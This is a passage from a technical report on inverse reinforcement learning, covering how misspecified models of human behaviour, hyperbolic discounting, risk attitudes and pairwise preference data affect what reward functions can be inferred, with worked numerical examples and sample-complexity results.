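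The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between reward functions, so an error of 0.095 counts as small whatever the true difference in reward between actions. If one action is really better by 0.05, such an error can reverse the preference. Skalse and Abate's STARC distance is then 1, but acting on the reversed preference would lose only 0.05 in reward. The STARC distance is the right measure for finding out what a person prefers, however slightly. The bound from Hong and colleagues is more informative than a worst-case result about faint preferences for someone who mainly wants to avoid large losses and knows the scale of the person's rewards.

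### Evidence from simulated people

The theorems don't establish how often serious errors occur. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) tested this by simulating people with several kinds of irrationality. It compared a program that used the correct model of each person with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, on randomly generated decision processes and in a driving environment. With the correct model, some irrationalities made the reward easier to infer and others made it harder. Using the wrong model harmed inference much more than any of these differences.

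In one of their examples, a short-sighted person in a grid can see at most four steps ahead. The person walks to a nearby reward without noticing another one farther away. A Boltzmann agent would do so only if the nearby reward was not much smaller than the distant one. Suppose γ = 0.9, with a reward of 1 four steps away and a reward of 5 six steps away. An observer who sees the person consistently head for the nearer reward, and assumes Boltzmann rationality, concludes that the farther one is worth less than 1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.23. Theorem 56 doesn't apply here, because the person's most frequent action isn't the best one.

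According to Skalse and Abate, the same experiments by Chan and colleagues show that the errors shrink as the model gets more accurate. This is more encouraging than the perturbation theorem, under which an almost perfect model can lead to the opposite reward. The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested particular biases on particular rewards, while the theorem concerns the worst combination of bias and reward.

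An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) show in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that this kind of error can be catastrophic. In the running example, suppose the way to B is closed on half the days, at random, and the observer doesn't know this. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 then goes to B on only 27 per cent of days. The observer infers that A is better by 0.98, and that the better action after B has a reward of −0.09 instead of 1.2.

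Imagining an option that doesn't exist can do less harm. If the observer wrongly believes the agent could also have chosen an action C at s0, a Boltzmann program will infer that C is very bad, because the agent never takes it. The odds between A and B are unaffected, so the program still infers that B is better by 0.18. The mistake matters only if C later becomes available, because a machine using the learned reward would then avoid C even if the person would have liked it best.

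## Do the results extend to other behavioural models and other kinds of data?

Nobody expects people to follow one of the three standard models exactly, so it matters whether the theorems also hold for other models. Many do, because their proofs rely on a property of the model rather than its formula. For example, Theorem 52, on using a learned reward under new transition probabilities, assumes only that S'-redistribution doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Anyone who proposes a new model can check that condition, often in a line or two, and apply the theorem if it holds.

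### Three properties to check

S'-redistribution doesn't affect an agent that judges actions only by their expected rewards. By the inheritance lemma, this includes every agent whose decision rule starts from Q*, the value of some fixed policy or the expected returns of whole policies, even if the rule uses those values badly. Examples are an agent that plans only three steps ahead and one that reliably picks the worst action, so all the theorems about a changed or misjudged transition function apply to both.

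The theorems about discounts assume a behavioural model that potential shaping doesn't affect. Skalse and Abate consider this natural for agents that discount exponentially, but it also requires the agent to compare actions only with each other. For example, a person might pick at random among the actions worth at least 0.85 and, if there are none, take the first on a list. In the running example A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1.08, so the person picks between them at random. Shaping with a potential of 1 at s0 lowers both values by 1, which puts them below 0.85, and the person then always takes whichever is listed first. This person's behaviour therefore contains some information about how good it is to be in a state at all, which behaviour under the standard models does not.

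A behavioural model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward makes only a small change in the action probabilities. Softmax models are continuous. The optimality model isn't, because raising both payoffs after A from just below 1.2 to just above it switches the agent from B to A. Under every continuous model, almost identical policies can come from opposite rewards (Theorem 72). The proof only uses rewards close to zero, so a model that is continuous near zero but jumps elsewhere has the same problem.

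| Agent | Unaffected by S'-redistribution | Unaffected by potential shaping | Continuous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes only optimal actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takes the best action nine times in ten, otherwise picks at random | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann or MCE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts any action worth at least 0.85 | Yes | No | No |
| Softmax over whole paths (the 2008 model) | No | Yes, without discounting | Yes |

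If the answer is no, the matching theorems don't apply, but showing that the learned reward is safe to use elsewhere would still take a separate argument.

### Why the size of rewards has to matter

Proposition 61 shows that if a continuous behavioural model depends only on the relative sizes of rewards, it prescribes the same behaviour for all rewards, so an observer can learn nothing about the reward from that behaviour. One might want such a model because doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are better. However, repeatedly halving any reward R would never change the model's policy, while the halved rewards would get arbitrarily close to the reward that is zero everywhere. By continuity, the policy for R must therefore be the policy for zero reward.

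A useful continuous model therefore has to respond to the stakes, as the Boltzmann model does when doubling the payoffs raises the probability of B from 0.545 to 0.589. A user who only wants the ordering of policies can ignore the stakes, and earlier results showed that a model can tolerate error exactly where its policies depend on something the user can ignore. Skalse and Abate therefore expect many other models to tolerate a wrong noise level, as the Boltzmann and MCE models do.

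That is an expectation rather than a theorem, because a model could respond to scale only near zero. They find such a model somewhat unnatural, but it isn't absurd. Imagine someone who picks the better of two options with probability 0.731 whenever they differ at all, whether by a penny or a pound. A small error in the observed frequency can't make this person's preference look like its opposite, so the problem in Theorem 72 disappears. But the model fits hardly any data. For example, no reward explains a person who picks one option 60 per cent of the time.

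### Agents who discount hyperbolically

The models so far discount exponentially, but studies in the behavioural sciences suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, where a reward t steps away has the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some k > 0. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the theory to any discount function d(t) with d(0) = 1. The running example has only two rewarded steps, which is too few to show the difference. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1/9 gives the second step a weight of 0.9, so it behaves just like an exponential agent with γ = 0.9.

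Their own example has three steps. A person can buy a gym membership, which pays −1, or go home. After buying it they can exercise, which pays −16, or go home. If they exercise, they enjoy the benefits one step later, which pays 30. Going home always pays 0. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so at the start the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. Only exponential discounting avoids such reversals in every environment.

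"Optimal" therefore splits into three:

- a resolute agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises;
- a naïve agent plans as if it would keep to them but reconsiders at each step, so it buys the membership and goes home;
- a sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it doesn't buy the membership.

Under exponential discounting, all three are the same as an optimal agent. The paper defines action values for each one and applies a softmax to them, which gives three variants of the Boltzmann model.

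### Why potential shaping changes

The gain and the loss in ordinary shaping cancel because each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. With hyperbolic weights, later steps shrink it by less. Seen from the start of the gym example, the first step of delay halves a reward, and the second reduces what remains by only a third.

Suppose we move the enjoyment of 30 into the reward for exercising. To someone about to exercise, 30 on the next step is worth 15 now, so the reward should become −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits. This doesn't change the choice between exercising and going home. At the start, however, the 30 was worth 10, and the 15 that replaced it is worth only 7.5, so the naïve agent no longer buys a membership. To restore its behaviour, the reward for buying has to be 1 instead of −1. The sophisticated agent never expected to exercise, so its reward for buying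 should stay at −1.

| Reward function | Buying | Exercising | Enjoying the benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Same behaviour for a naïve agent | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Same behaviour for a sophisticated agent | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The right correction therefore depends on the type of agent, the environment and the original reward. No simple formula gives it, but it exists for any potential Φ in any environment whose runs have a fixed maximum length. Working backwards from the last step, Skalse and Abate build a reward that lowers every action value by Φ(s) (Theorem 5). They call this naïve or sophisticated potential shaping. By Theorems 6 and 7, a softmax policy of either type determines the reward only up to the matching kind of shaping. Observers of hyperbolic agents thus face about as much ambiguity as before, but over a different set of rewards.

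The same problem arises with discounts. Suppose a machine observes the naïve person and then plans for them with exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, perhaps because the person would endorse more patience. Under the original reward, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the machine should get them to exercise. Under the other reward in the table, buying and exercising is worth only 0.1, while buying and going home is worth 1. The machine can't tell from the person's behaviour which of these rewards is theirs.

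Theorem 9 extends this to almost every environment with a maximum run length. Unless d(1) equals γ, every reward has a counterpart with the same behaviour but different optimal policies at γ. The proof takes the earliest state that the agent's actions can affect, adds x for entering it and subtracts x/d(1) for leaving. The two don't cancel when seen from further back, but no earlier choice affects whether the agent gets there, so the discrepancy is the same for every option. If d(1) does equal γ, as with k = 1/9 and γ = 0.9, the weights still differ at the next step (0.818 against 0.81), and by Theorem 8 some environment reveals the difference.

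The results about changed transition probabilities still hold without changes, since all three types of agent still judge actions by expected rewards. The proof of Theorem 72 needs the behavioural model to be continuous near zero reward. The sophisticated agent's model is continuous there, but not everywhere. If the benefits of exercise rise from just below 32 to just above it, the agent starts to expect that it will exercise. Its value for buying then jumps from −1 to 1.67, and with β = 1 its probability of buying jumps from 0.27 to 0.84.

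Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so the theory covers only environments where every run must end. The paper gives no distances between compatible rewards. It also leaves the effects of assuming the wrong discount function to future work, though part of the answer already follows from its results. An observer who wants the optimal policies at γ can't be guaranteed to find them by assuming exponential discounting, because if the data don't determine the answer under the correct model, no wrong model can give the right answer for every reward.

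The exact ambiguity of resolute agents is also unknown, because their behaviour can depend on the time. In another example in the paper, an agent chooses between 2 now and 3 a step later. If it faces the choice at the start, it compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If it arrives two steps later, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits. An observer who sees both choices learns how the agent trades off the same rewards at two rates. This helped with exponential agents earlier and might help here too.

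### Agents who are still learning

When a person is still finding out what they like, the data record a changing policy, so the observer has no fixed policy to invert. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a vanishing average shortfall isn't enough to reveal the rewards themselves by considering a learner who always picks the same action. This learner has no shortfall whether that action is the only good one or all the actions are equally good, so the observer can't tell the two cases apart. An optimal agent that ignores tied actions is uninformative for the same reason.

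Finding the best action is easy by comparison. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer can predict that the learner's last action is the best. The total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the learner's.

A learner who chooses Boltzmann-rationally from improving estimates reveals more. Suppose the errors in the estimates add up to at most √T after T moves. Over 10,000 moves, the average error is at most 0.01 per action, which can shift the inferred gap between two actions by about 0.02. The observer's sampling error over the same number of moves was also about 0.02 when the actions were nearly equal in value, so the learner's early ignorance does limited harm. The bound is much looser if some action is rare, because its denominator contains the smallest action probability.

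With several states, the guarantee covers action values only once their total in each state is fixed, so it doesn't reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping. "Vanishing shortfall" describes a large set of learning rules, so an observer who knew a learner's actual rule might do better than the impossibility result suggests. For example, someone who gives up on terrible options sooner than on mediocre ones shows how bad each of them is.

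### Agents who avoid risk

The theory is least helpful on risk. Skalse and Abate cite work by Singh and colleagues (2018) on IRL for risk-sensitive agents but don't characterise the ambiguity for such agents. They leave prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risky choices, for future work.

A single choice gives some idea of what changes. Suppose a person values a payoff x at u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so that large gains add little and large losses hurt a lot, and applies a softmax with β = 1 to the average of u. A safe payoff of 1 is worth 0.63 to them. An even gamble for 2 or 0 is worth 0.43, and one for 4 or −2 is worth −2.70. The two gambles have the same expected payoff, but this person treats them very differently, so S'-redistribution does affect their behaviour and Theorem 52 doesn't apply. (A Boltzmann observer who takes the person to be indifferent to risk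 will conclude that the payoffs of the milder gamble average 0.8 instead of 1.)

Knowing u also limits the mistakes the observer can make when the odds change. A risk-averse person with the earlier gambler's stakes of ±100 would almost never gamble, so the observer could tell them apart from someone who gets 0 either way. If this person treats a gamble at even odds like a sure 0, then u(win) = −u(loss). Because u is always below 1, such a gamble has an expected utility of less than 0.02 at a 51 per cent chance of winning, compared with 0.63 for the safe payoff. The chance of winning would have to exceed about 82 per cent before the observer could be wrong about which is better.

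This depends on knowing u. It also becomes harder over several steps, because a person who is cautious about their total return may judge a later gamble differently depending on what they have already collected. A reward defined on single transitions generally can't express that.

### Comparisons in place of demonstrations

Nothing in the framework requires the data to be a policy. Skalse and Abate give the example of a judge who ranks complete runs by their returns. The reward object f then maps a reward function to an ordering of runs, and the algorithm looks for a reward with the same ordering. Developers use data of this kind to train reward models for language models, though their judges usually compare two items at a time and aren't always consistent. The standard description of such a judge is the Bradley–Terry model,

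P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y1) − r(y2)))),

where r is the score of an item. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is a useful approximation that often works well. It is also a Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual training loss as fitting a choice model in which the alternatives are segments of runs.

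Comparisons can reveal what demonstrations hide because a judge can say whether winning the gamble is better than the safe payoff of 1, while a demonstrator can only choose whether to gamble. The person with stakes of ±100 will almost always prefer winning, while the one who gets 0 either way will prefer the safe payoff 73 per cent of the time. S'-redistribution therefore changes the data, and the theorem about new transition probabilities is no longer an obstacle. One can even ask the judge about outcomes that never happen in the original environment.

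A perfectly consistent judge reveals less about the rewards than an inconsistent one. Suppose the agent can take a safe payoff of 1 or a gamble that pays 1.5 or 0 at even odds. The judge ranks winning above the safe payoff and the safe payoff above losing, and would give the same ranking if the prize were 4. But the gamble is worth 0.75 with the smaller prize and 2 with the larger, so the ranking doesn't even determine the best action in the original environment. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers winning to the safe payoff 62 per cent of the time when the prize is 1.5 and 95 per cent when it is 4, which reveals the size of the prize. If the environment had no randomness, the ranking would be enough, because the best plan would be the one that leads to the best run.

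Potential shaping changes the returns of all runs equally if they begin in the same state and continue to the end, so comparing those runs still does not reveal it. Theorems 54 and 55 therefore apply to such comparisons, and a user who wants to plan with a different discount is no better off with them than with demonstrations.

Comparing short segments might fix this. A judge who sees only the first move of the running example is in the same position as the earlier agent with one move left, and picks B with probability 0.5 under the original rewards and 0.746 under the shaped ones. Those choices would show whether the person enjoys going to B, but only if the judge scores a segment by the rewards inside it. A judge who also considers where a segment leads will prefer B by 0.18 under both reward functions and pick it with probability 0.545, as a Boltzmann demonstrator does. Interpreting comparison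 data therefore also requires a behavioural model, and the conclusion here depends entirely on which of these two models of the judge is right.

### What identification results say about preference data

For a language model, an item is usually an answer y to a prompt x, with score r(x, y). As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, adding a constant that depends only on the prompt leaves every comparison probability unchanged. This corresponds to potential shaping in a one-step problem. The constant does no harm if the scores are only used to choose between answers to the same prompt. But an answer that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 3 on another.

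*ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed set of items. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, the fitted scores are unique up to one added constant when one can follow arrows from any item to any other. If an answer loses every comparison, no arrow leaves it, and the likelihood keeps rising as its score falls. If judges never compare answers to different prompts, the scores for each prompt have their own added constant. A neural network will still give answers to different prompts scores that look comparable, because it generalises from shared features, but those comparisons come from the network's inductive bias.

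The conclusions change again when judges disagree with each other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't identify how preferences vary across a population, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. For example, in one population, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six rankings are equally common. If each person judges a single pair, every comparison splits evenly in both populations. Yet B is everybody's second choice in the first population and a third of people's last choice in the second. This difference matters to anyone looking for an answer that nobody ranks last.

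A Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the related point that this kind of reward learning can act as a hidden rule for weighing people's preferences against each other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, is a different algorithm but has the same problem because it uses the same choice model.

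Sometimes no score fits the data. If people prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that they prefer A to C 84.5 per cent of the time. Real people may do so less often, or may even prefer C to A. No reward is then compatible with the data, so guarantees about compatible rewards don't cover what the algorithm returns. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from this problem and examines which data a Bradley–Terry reward can represent, without assuming that the data came from such a model.

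### Learning the model itself

If every fixed model is wrong, the observer could try to learn the model from data as well. But if the observer learns the model and the reward together from the same behaviour, neither the behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations can separate the two, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue.

Their argument allows every possible planner. With a smaller set of candidates, the outcome depends on how the candidates differ. Suppose the observer knows that someone is a Boltzmann agent but doesn't know β. Learning β and the reward together doesn't affect the ordering of policies, since a wrong β only rescales the reward. More generally, suppose f is unambiguous enough for the user, and every candidate is either f or a model that f tolerates. Each candidate then acts as f would for an equivalent reward, so any two explanations of the same behaviour involve equivalent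 rewards, and the observer doesn't have to find out which candidate is right. But if β may also be negative, so that the person might be trying to do badly, the behaviour no longer determines the ordering. For example, in a single choice between two options, β = 1 with one reward and β = −1 with its negative give the same behaviour.

We can't tell which model is right from how well it fits the behaviour. The Boltzmann and MCE models can each reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so both will perfectly fit anyone who follows such a policy.

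Separating the two tasks is more promising. An observer could first learn the model by watching the person where the rewards are known, then use it where they are unknown. In the running example, suppose the observer pays the person 1, 1, 1.2 and 0 for the final actions and sees the person go to B 44.8 per cent of the time. No Boltzmann model with positive β fits this, because B has the higher optimal value and should be chosen at least half the time. The MCE model with α = 1 does fit. With about 370 observed first moves, a share of 44.8 per cent would be two standard errors below one half.

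In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps. Skalse and Abate credit them with pioneering the idea of learning behavioural models from data, and report that Shah and colleagues concluded from their experiments that this approach faces significant practical difficulties.

There are difficulties in principle as well. The person has to want only the payments, since someone who also enjoys going to B would distort the first step. They also have to pursue their own goals in the same way as they pursue the observer's payments. And a finite number of paid tasks shows what the model does for only finitely many rewards, so the observer still needs an assumption about the rest. Even if that assumption is correct, learning the model removes only the misspecification. An observer who knows for certain that someone is an MCE agent with α = 1 still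 can't tell from their choices whether they enjoy going to B.

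## What does this kind of analysis miss about real algorithms?

Guarantees about a behavioural model assume that an algorithm has the agent's exact policy and finds a compatible reward. Real programs often fail to meet these conditions. Many build rewards from a few features, so there may be no compatible reward to find. They also have limited demonstrations, and those that train neural networks may stop far from the best answer. Two programs with the same model can then return different rewards, and a theorem about the model gives no reason to prefer either.

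### Behaviour that no available reward explains

Suppose a person chooses each morning between walking to work and taking the bus. On dry days they walk 88 per cent of the time, so the log-odds in favour of walking are 2. On wet days they walk half the time, so the log-odds are 0. An observer assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and a reward whose only feature marks walking and has weight θ. The person's choice doesn't affect the weather, so the model predicts log-odds of θ every day, and no single value of θ can fit both dry and wet days.

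Any program's estimate of θ is a compromise that depends on the criterion it uses. Maximum likelihood makes the predicted share of walking equal the overall observed share. If half the days are dry, that share is (0.881 + 0.5)/2 = 0.690, which gives θ = log(0.690/0.310) = 0.80. If nine days in ten are dry, the share is 0.843 and θ is 1.68. A program that minimises the squared error in the log-odds averages the log-odds instead.

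| Criterion | θ if half the days are dry | θ if nine in ten are dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| Least squares on the log-odds | 1 | 1.8 |
| Margin of 1, with slack | 1 | 1 |

More data won't remove these differences. Each θ leads to a different policy, so the model has no ambiguity on this class of rewards, and an analysis of ambiguity wouldn't predict the differences.

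The behavioural model may be correct here, since the person could be an exact Boltzmann agent with a dislike of rain that the observer's reward can't express. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* calls this statistical misspecification, as opposed to behavioural misspecification, where the assumed decision rule is wrong. Skalse and Abate exclude both versions of the problem by requiring that f can produce every policy that g produces.

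The size of the disagreement depends on how badly the class fits. If the log-odds were 1.01 on dry days and 0.99 on wet ones, maximum likelihood and least squares would both give an estimate between those two numbers, whatever the mix of dry and wet days. A positive result about compatible rewards therefore fails gradually for these two criteria as the fit worsens. The impossibility results don't weaken, because they don't depend on the program ending at a compatible reward.

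### What each family does with the walker

In this example, maximum causal entropy methods give the same answer as maximum likelihood because they match the expert's feature totals, and the only feature is walking.

A Bayesian program also ends at 0.80 if half the days are dry, as long as its prior allows that value. After 10,000 mornings, its posterior has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, even though 0.80 is just the best compromise and the person's log-odds aren't close to it in any weather.

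The person uses both options in both kinds of weather, so θ = 0 is the only weight compatible with the optimality model. The method of Kim and colleagues accepts a range of weights because it allows a shortfall up to a declared limit. If we ignore the paper's scaling of rewards, a limit of 0.25 allows any θ from −0.36 to 0.81 when half the days are dry, and from −0.30 to 1.59 when nine in ten are. The range still depends on the weather during data collection, but the user can at least see that the data allow more than one answer.

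Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns policies, and here it needs only "always walk" and "always take the bus". Choosing between them with probabilities 0.69 and 0.31 matches the person's total exactly, so the mixture does as well as the person under any weight θ. That guarantee doesn't cover the person's real reward, which also depends on rain, and on wet days the mixture makes them walk too often.

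The reward GenPQR returns depends on its policy classifier. If the classifier can use the weather, it finds log-odds of 2 and 0, and the reward depends on the weather. If the classifier has only one weight, it makes the same compromise as maximum likelihood.

The best compromise depends on where someone will use the reward. A maximum-likelihood program fitted to data with nine dry days in ten predicts that the person will walk on 84 per cent of wet mornings, when the true figure is 50. The mix of situations in the data has become one of the program's assumptions, although it is not part of f.

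Restricting the reward to a small class reduces the data needed, and a few well-chosen features can carry over to new environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly. Leaving aside the computation required, they prefer IRL when a small class of rewards can produce the expert's behaviour but the policy is hard to describe directly, and cloning when a small class of policies contains the expert's and no available reward produces that policy.

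### Estimating the whole set of compatible rewards

Another line of work avoids choosing a reward. It estimates the set of all compatible rewards, called the feasible reward set, and leaves the choice for later. Metelli and others proposed this in 2021, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data it takes. They assume an optimal expert, runs of H steps and rewards between −1 and 1. A reward within these limits is feasible exactly when it has the form

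r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(S')] − L_h(s, a),

where h is the step and V can be any function of states that is zero after the last step. L is zero for actions the expert takes, and any number from zero upwards for the others. For a Boltzmann agent with known β, the observer can read the losses L off the policy. For an optimal agent they are free, apart from the limits on rewards.

The estimated set counts as accurate to within ε if every reward in either set has a neighbour in the other that differs from it by at most ε at every state, action and step. With S states and A actions, any algorithm that achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ needs, on some problem, a number of samples of order

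(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

Sampling every action in every state equally often is enough to match the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the exact bound is about 6.8 million samples.

The bound holds even if the learner already knows the expert's policy, so all of these samples go into learning how the environment works. Skalse and Abate's framework doesn't account for them, because it takes the transition function as given. The extra factor of S arises because the learner has to recover the whole set of rewards. V could be anything, so the learner has to know the full distribution over next states. Metelli and colleagues note that earlier work compared each set with only one reference reward from the other, which is an easier problem. The bounds in that earlier work grow in proportion to S instead of S².

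### Restrictions that make the set jump

A small error in the estimate of the environment should cause only a small error in the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues prove this for rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the step, but it fails under several common restrictions.

In a version of one of their examples, the expert picks an action that leads to state X with probability 0.501 and otherwise to state Y, over an alternative that gives even odds. If rewards depend only on the state, the expert must like X at least as much as Y. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for X and −1 for Y, but the learner estimates the probability as 0.499. It then concludes that the expert likes Y at least as much as X, so the closest feasible reward to the truth is 0 for both states, which is off by 1. The reward can be off by this much however small the error in the probability is.

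If rewards can depend on actions, the learner can solve the problem by keeping 1 for X and −1 for Y and adding a bonus of just 0.002 for the action itself.

State-only rewards let AIRL determine a difference in reward that would otherwise stay ambiguous, but they also make the answer fragile when data is limited. Requiring a minimum gap between the expert's action and the alternatives is also risky, since a small error in the transition probabilities can leave no feasible reward. The identification results therefore look too favourable for these restricted reward classes, where identification works best.

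An accurate estimate of the set of feasible rewards also doesn't guarantee an accurate choice from it. Metelli and colleagues leave this as an open question, and Ng and Russell's linear programme shows why it is hard. With a penalty of λ = 1.895 in the running example, the programme assigns a reward of 1 to the better action after B and 0 to everything else. If the learner wrongly estimates that B fails one time in a hundred and leads straight to the end state, the benefit per unit of that reward drops from 1.9 to 1.891. This is below the penalty, so the programme returns zero everywhere. The chosen reward therefore changes by 1, even though the feasible set, which included zero all along, hardly changes.

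### Fixed datasets and many states

The original feasible set requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) calls this an unrealistic target for a fixed dataset, unless the data cover the whole space. In the running example, an optimal agent's data never cover the state after A.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) requires only that the expert's expected return from the start is the highest possible. If first moves give no reward, the rewards after A can then be anything up to 1.2, in either order. The paper also shows that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, even in linear decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features.

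An alternative to sorting rewards into feasible and infeasible is to grade them by how far the expert's expected return falls short of the best return under each reward. The smaller the shortfall, the more compatible the reward. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) introduced this measure for optimal experts. A program explores the environment, takes a candidate reward and checks whether its shortfall is below a threshold. In the linear case, the amount of data the program needs grows with the square of the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

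When the expert makes mistakes, the grading can favour a wrong reward over the true one. The Boltzmann agent in the running example earns 0.862 on average out of a possible 1.08, so the true reward has a shortfall of 0.218. A reward of zero everywhere has no shortfall, so it counts as more compatible. Lazzati and colleagues let the user set a lower limit on the shortfall as well as an upper one. A lower limit of 0.1 excludes the zero reward, but it doesn't exclude the true payoffs divided by two, which have a shortfall of 0.109. The user's two limits take the place of the behavioural model, and they contain less information than a softmax with a known β.

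### Demonstrators who all make mistakes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) found that adding sub-optimal demonstrators to data from one optimal expert can also narrow the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set can come close to the right one even without an optimal expert. This requires that, for every badly wrong reward, the data include a demonstrator whose behaviour is further from optimal under that reward than the declared limit allows. The declared limits also have to be nearly tight, because loose limits rule out almost no rewards.

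Their main experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where taking the right portal saves a long walk. In one version, each demonstrator knows about a single portal and ignores the others. The authors measure how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rises from 1 to 20, their method reduces this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043, while a maximum-entropy baseline barely improves, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator instead knows one more portal than the last, the final figures are 0.002 for their method and 0.330 for the baseline.

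They report a similar pattern for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on arithmetic tasks with five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the baseline. Giving every answer the same score would count as 50 per cent.

These results show what a different behavioural assumption can achieve, and model-level theory predicts much of the baseline's failure. At any portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past. A softmax model assigns the highest value to the most frequent action, which here is walking past. A better optimiser or more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help. Kim and colleagues prove that the baseline's error can stay above a fixed level even when the bound on their own method's error is arbitrarily small.

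### How fast methods on the softmax model converge

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study the MCE model with runs of fixed length and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, assuming that different weights always lead to different behaviour. Once the number n of demonstrated runs is large enough, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n. So does the avoidable part of the difference between the expert's runs and the learned policy's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Earlier bounds on the corresponding quantity shrank only as 1/√n. If transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no algorithm can beat the new rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

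The guarantee also covers experts whose behaviour no available reward explains, but the estimate then converges to the available reward that fits best. For the walker, with half the days dry, that is θ = 0.80. After 10,000 mornings, limited data adds only about 0.00005 to the expected KL divergence, while having only one feature adds 0.09, which more data would not reduce.

The paper measures errors in the weights by their effect on behaviour, so errors that hardly affect it count for little. In a choice between two equally good actions, a squared error of 0.0001 on this scale means the learned difference in reward is off by 0.02. If one action is better by 10, the same squared error means the difference is off by about 1.5. An error like that matters little for predicting what the person will do, but it could matter to someone who wants to add the learned reward to others in a new environment.

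### Two criteria that agree only in the limit

This report earlier described feature matching and maximum likelihood as the same MCE method. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two are equivalent when data is unlimited or transitions are deterministic. With limited data and random transitions, they can give different results, because in feature matching the expert's good or bad luck affects the inferred goals.

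For example, suppose a person chooses between a safe payoff of 0 and an even gamble that pays θ for a win and 0 for a loss. In ten choices they gamble five times and win four of those. The MCE model with α = 1 predicts that they gamble with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ/2)). Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, which split evenly, so it gives θ = 0. Feature matching chooses θ so that the model's expected number of wins in ten choices is four. This requires a gamble probability of 0.8, so θ = 2 log 4 ≈ 2.77. If all five gambles had won, the probability would have to be 1, which no finite θ can produce.

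By the paper's asymptotic formula, feature matching needs three times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood to be equally accurate when the person is indifferent. But its optimisation problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a false optimum, whereas the likelihood in general isn't convex when transitions are random. It isn't known whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and fast to compute in such environments. Analysing f alone can't reveal this trade-off between accuracy and computation, since both criteria lead to the same answer given enough demonstrations.

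### When the agent is nearly optimal

The GenPQR paper bounds the error in the reward itself, once the user has supplied a normalisation. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants for how well the data cover the environment, the bound is

(1/(1 − γ)) × [ε_F + √(d_F/n) + √(d_U/(p n))].

Here n is the number of observed transitions, d_F and d_U measure how flexible the regression and the policy classifier are, and p is a lower limit on every action's probability. The error ε_F arises because the regression can't represent the functions it has to learn, so more data doesn't reduce it.

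The limit p matters a lot for agents who rarely make mistakes. For the earlier Boltzmann agent with β = 50, which almost never goes to A, 1/√p is about 90, compared with 1.4 for an agent that chooses evenly between two actions. An observer who knows the policy exactly can work out the reward gaps equally well at any β. But when data is limited, rare mistakes are the only evidence of how bad the worse action is, so a very competent agent reveals little about it.

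van der Laan and colleagues also require every action's probability to stay above some fixed limit, and they assume a known discount. Under these and further technical conditions, their estimates of quantities such as a policy's value have errors that shrink as 1/√n. Their confidence intervals account for sampling error when the softmax model is correct. If the person follows a different model, the interval can close in on the wrong number.

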